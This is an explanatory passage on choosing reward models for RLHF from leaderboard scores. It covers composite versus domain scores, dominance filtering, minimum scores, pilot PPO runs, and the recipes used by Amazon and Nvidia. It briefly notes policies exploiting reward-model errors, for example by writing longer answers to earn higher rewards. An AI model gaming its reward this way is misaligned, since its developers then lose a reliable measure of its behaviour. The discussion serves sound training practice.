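The handbook by the OECD and the European Commission calls the two camps aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators argue that a summary helps people make decisions and is easier to read than many separate measures. Charles (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, adds that composite indices can focus and direct policy debates. The economist Amartya Sen was a prominent critic of such summaries, but he changed his mind when he saw how much attention and debate the Human Development Index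 attracted.

People who oppose combining scores would stop at a well-chosen set of separate measures. They worry mainly that the weights are arbitrary and that a composite can hide a serious failing in one dimension, which makes it harder to see what needs fixing. The OECD acknowledges in the notes to some of its own composites that users often misread them because they can't see how the scores were calculated.

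The best argument for combining reward model scores into one is that training a policy with every model on a leaderboard would take too much compute, so something has to shorten the list. Malik and colleagues ran their benchmark on 160 models in about 30 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). One of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours, which is about 4,000 times the compute needed to benchmark one model.

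A composite score is good enough to cut 188 models to 20, but the domain scores are a better guide to choosing among those 20. Mazziotta (2024) accepts a similar compromise in the title *The perfect composite index does not exist (but we have to use it)*. Mazziotta, of Italy's national statistics institute, argues that people can't take in more than three dimensions at once. The index Mazziotta developed with Adriano Pareto subtracts a penalty for uneven scores from the mean, and a publisher can show the two separately. The original index uses standardised scores, but on raw RewardBench 2 percentages the penalty would be 1.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.1 for QRM-Gemma-2-27B (own calculation).

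Another option is to replace the sum with rules. Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules*, use the Glasgow Coma Scale as an example. Doctors add up a patient's scores for eye opening, speech and movement, so patients with different injuries can have the same total. An if–then rule specifies which responses put a patient in a class. For reward models, a rule might be that a model is worth testing if it scores at least 90 on Safety and 80 on Factuality. Three of the 21 published models pass: Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the two LMUnit judges. The rule makes the reason for a failure easy to see, even when the failure looks harsh, as with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which misses the Factuality requirement by 0.1 points.

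### Copying the recipe of a top model

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a top reward model, meaning its training data and settings, instead of using its finished weights. Developers can then use that recipe to train a base model that matches the policy.

Two of their runs show why. Both reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but one started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the other from Tulu 8B SFT, which was also the starting point for the policy. The Llama-based model scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 and the Tulu-based one 67.9. After PPO, the policy averaged 54.5 with the Llama-based reward model and 60.4 with the Tulu-based one. A developer who used the same recipe to train a reward model from the policy's own starting model would therefore have scored five points lower on the leaderboard but ended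 up with a policy that averaged almost six points higher.

Copying a recipe also takes little compute compared with PPO. Training a reward model with 8 billion parameters took 64 GPU hours per pass through the data, a twelfth of what one PPO run took, and a 70-billion-parameter model took 1,280 GPU hours per pass. The team's experiments are some guide to what to copy. Combining the Tulu and Skywork data gave a better average score than either alone on all five of the smaller base models, and eight of the 18 best reward models had trained for two passes instead of the usual one.

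The advice only works if the maker of the top model has published its data. It also matters less for best-of-N, where Malik and colleagues consider the leaderboard a reasonable guide to picking a finished model.

### A selection procedure and its costs

The procedure below starts with the steps that take the least compute and time, so that only a few models reach the more demanding ones. The compute figures are based on those Malik and colleagues report for models with 8 billion parameters. The working times are rough estimates.

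| Step | Cost | When a small team can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use | None | Never |
| 2. Drop models that another beats in every relevant domain | Minutes, with a spreadsheet | If only a few models are available |
| 3. Set minimum scores | Minutes, plus about 8 GPU minutes to retest a borderline model | If no single weakness would rule a model out |
| 4. Weight the remaining domains | A few hours to sort about 400 prompts | If three or fewer models remain |
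| 5. Test the shortlist on the policy's own answers | About 10 GPU minutes per model to score 8,000 answers, plus generating and checking them | Never |
| 6. Run training pilots | Up to 768 GPU hours per run | For best-of-N and data filtering |

For best-of-N and data filtering, the leaderboard can guide most of the choice. For PPO, it is mainly useful for ruling out poor models, and the choice among the rest should depend on steps 5 and 6.

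Step 2 removes dominated models and needs no weights. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high in every relevant domain and higher in at least one. No weighted average can then rank the dominated model first, and the dominated model can't pass a minimum score that the other fails. On the published RewardBench 2 table, this step removes ten of the 21 models (own calculation). The leading Skywork model dominates nine of them, and LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b dominates the tenth, Ai2's 70-billion-parameter model.

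The result depends on which domains are relevant. If a developer doesn't need Ties, only five models remain: the leading Skywork model, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, the two Gemini models and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The last remains only because of its tiny lead on Safety, so a developer could reasonably drop it too. For PPO, it's safer to compare only models of the same lineage at this step. Otherwise, a strong model built on Llama could eliminate the one reward model that matches a Qwen policy.

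Developers apply minimum scores before weights because a model can fail unacceptably in one category and still have a high average. The minimums also need a margin for sampling error. On Safety, a model would have to score about 92.3 for a developer to be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 90.

The weights should reflect each domain's share of the prompts that the reward model will score. A developer can draw about 400 of these prompts at random and sort them into domains by the main skill each requires. If 30% of the sample falls in one domain, the standard error of that share is 2.3 percentage points, so there is little reason to sort thousands. Prompts that a program can grade shouldn't count, because the reward model won't score them.

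In step 5, the policy generates perhaps 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and every reward model on the shortlist scores them. The developer then checks how often each model's top-scored answer is right. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of reward models for image captions, recommends this test. In that study, retraining a reward model on verified answers from the policy improved its choice of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected the better version.

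The developer can use the same answers to check for other problems, such as whether scores barely differ between answers, which would slow PPO down, or whether the longest answer consistently scores highest. For mathematics, the developer should also compare the reward model with a majority vote among the 16 answers, which requires no reward model.

Pilot runs are necessary for PPO because the policy's answers change during training. One run per reward model isn't enough to separate close candidates, because chance affects each run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) averages three runs with different random seeds for each pair of reward model and starting policy, measured on a fixed set of 500 prompts. Three full-length runs for each of two reward models would take about 4,600 GPU hours at Malik and colleagues' rate. A small team could use a smaller policy or stop earlier, but short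 runs can favour reward models with widely spread scores, whose advantage may fade later.

A team should judge every pilot by outside tests instead of the reward being optimized. Each pilot should also include a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, DPO did about as well as PPO with a well-matched reward model, so the team may not need PPO.

### Two teams with the same table

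Suppose team A wants to generate many worked solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems and keep the best for further training. The problems ask for explanations and proofs, so a program can't check the solutions. The Math domain is relevant, and so is Factuality, because an explanation can contain false statements. The team gives Math 80% of the weight and Factuality 20%.

Team B wants to train a general assistant with PPO. It requires a Safety score of at least 90 and sets the weights by sorting a sample of its prompts: 35% for Factuality, 30% for Focus, 10% each for Precise IF, Math and Safety, and 5% for Ties. The next table shows the resulting scores for five models (own calculations).

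| Model | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9 | Fails the Safety minimum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 76.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 79.0 | 87.3 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 75.6 | 85.9 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 74.2 | 84.4 |

Team A would pick Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks fifth on the leaderboard. It leads the top Skywork model by 12.2 points in Math, or 22 of 183 problems, and trails it by 9.1 points in Factuality. Gemini stays first as long as Math has more than 43% of the weight, so the team can be quite wrong about its weights without changing its choice. Between 35% and 43%, the Skywork model would win, and below 35%, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b would.

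Practical limits could change the choice. Gemini is a commercial model that the team can't run on its own machines, and rating answers one at a time would take 1.6 million requests for 100,000 problems with 16 solutions each. Malik and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges often give several answers the same rating, which makes it harder to pick the best. Of the two small Skywork V2 models that the team could download, the Llama-based one scores 77.6 in Math and the Qwen-based one scores 77.0. That gap amounts to a single test problem, so the team should choose between them in step 5.

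Team B's first choice is the leading Skywork model. The next table (own calculations) shows how far each weight could move before another model that passes the Safety minimum ranked first. As one weight changes, the other five keep their proportions to one another.

| Domain | Team B's weight | Range that leaves the choice unchanged | Model that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 35% | 0–57% | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b |
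| Precise IF | 10% | 0–100% | None |
| Math | 10% | 0–63% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Safety | 10% | 0–98% | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
| Focus | 30% | 0–100% | None |
| Ties | 5% | 0–17% | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b |

Of the weights the team chose, only the one for Ties is close to its limit. The team should check that weight more carefully if many of its users ask for ideas, names or examples, where several answers are equally good.

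The two teams disagree mainly because they weight Math differently. The Safety minimum excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro from team B's list, but the model would have finished outside the top ten under team B's weights anyway. Without the minimum, Gemini would overtake the Skywork model only if Math had more than 47% of the weight.

Team B's choice of model could still be wrong even if its choice of weights is stable. The Skywork model leads LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b by 1.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 if their errors are independent. More importantly, nobody has shown that such a lead predicts PPO results. If the policy is a Qwen3 model, the team should use the lineage exception to keep Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which step 2 would otherwise remove. It scores 82.6 with team B's weights but may still do best in the pilots.

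### How recent training recipes chose

Two detailed public recipes show how large developers choose a reward model. One is Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which post-trains GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The last stage uses scores from a reward model. The team chose Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B because it was open and let others reproduce the work without new human labels. They report no comparison with other reward models.

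This was an odd choice by the procedure above. The model ranks sixth on the published RewardBench 2 table, scores below the Llama-based Skywork model of the same size in all six domains, and comes from a different family than the policy. The stage still improved the policy. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges open-ended answers, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Another reward model might have done better or worse, but the result shows that using a reward model from a different family doesn't always ruin training.

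The team put more effort into choosing prompts. It used the reward model to score the preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. The average gap between the two was largest in HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points, but in training the reward rose slowly on HelpSteer3 prompts, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team settled on HH-RLHF, where the gap was only 4.2 points, after removing prompts with empty or otherwise defective answers. Evidently, a reward model can separate the answers in a dataset well and still score the policy's own answers poorly.

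Chang and colleagues also left out prompts with complex instructions, because the reward model couldn't reliably identify answers that met all the constraints. This weakness was partly predictable from the model's Precise IF score of 50.0.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, who trained the Nemotron-Cascade models, chose their reward model mainly by its score on the first RewardBench. They found that reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't always produce the best policy. They trained their own reward models on 82,000 preference pairs, starting from Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, and tried them in training runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

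| Size of reward model | RewardBench 1 |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The scores span only three points, but the pilot runs differed more. With the smallest reward model, the policy earned higher rewards largely by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The smallest model also needed several extra techniques to keep training from collapsing, so a cheaper reward model can take more engineering time. Those techniques extended the stable part of the run from 350 to 950 steps.

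Wang and colleagues also limited the prompts to ones from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts sometimes made training collapse. They left out mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 result by 2%. After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter thinking model scored 20.8 points lower on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, partly because the selected reward model favoured qualities that conflicted with strict constraints. A later stage, which used a program to check the constraints, more than made up for the loss.

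Nvidia put the reward model stage first in its pipeline to make later training more efficient, while Amazon put it last to limit how long the policy could exploit the reward model's errors. Both teams kept prompts from domains where the reward model was weak away from it, which may be easier than finding a reward model without weaknesses.

### What a leaderboard could publish

Most of the information that would make these choices easier already exists or takes little work to calculate. The last column describes Malik and colleagues' published table for RewardBench 2, unless it names another source.

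| Information | What it would help with | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Domain scores with errors | Telling real gaps from chance | Scores but no errors; readers can estimate them from the item counts |
| Rank ranges | Seeing which places depend on the scoring method | None |
| Adjustable weights | Ranking models for one's own prompts | None; the first RewardBench site let visitors leave out one section |
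| A stated purpose | Knowing which decisions the ranking supports | The paper discusses best-of-N and PPO separately, but there is one ranking for both |
| Lineage | Matching a reward model to a policy | Many names include the base model; no column for it or for the training data |

Adjustable weights would help most with best-of-N and filtering. The site could also show the range of weights over which the leading model stays first, as in team B's table, so that users don't spend time refining weights that make no difference. For PPO, a warning beside the ranking would be more useful than adjustable weights. Corrente and colleagues cite a principle that applies here, that quantitative assessments should match their purpose and context.

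Lineage is the only item in the table that would require new information from developers, and it should cover training data as well as base models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines five reward models and notes that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B shares training-data lineage with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. A team that shortlisted both might think they were independent, even though they could make the same mistakes. The Skywork model is the most downloaded of the five and once led the first RewardBench, so any errors it passes on could affect many policies.
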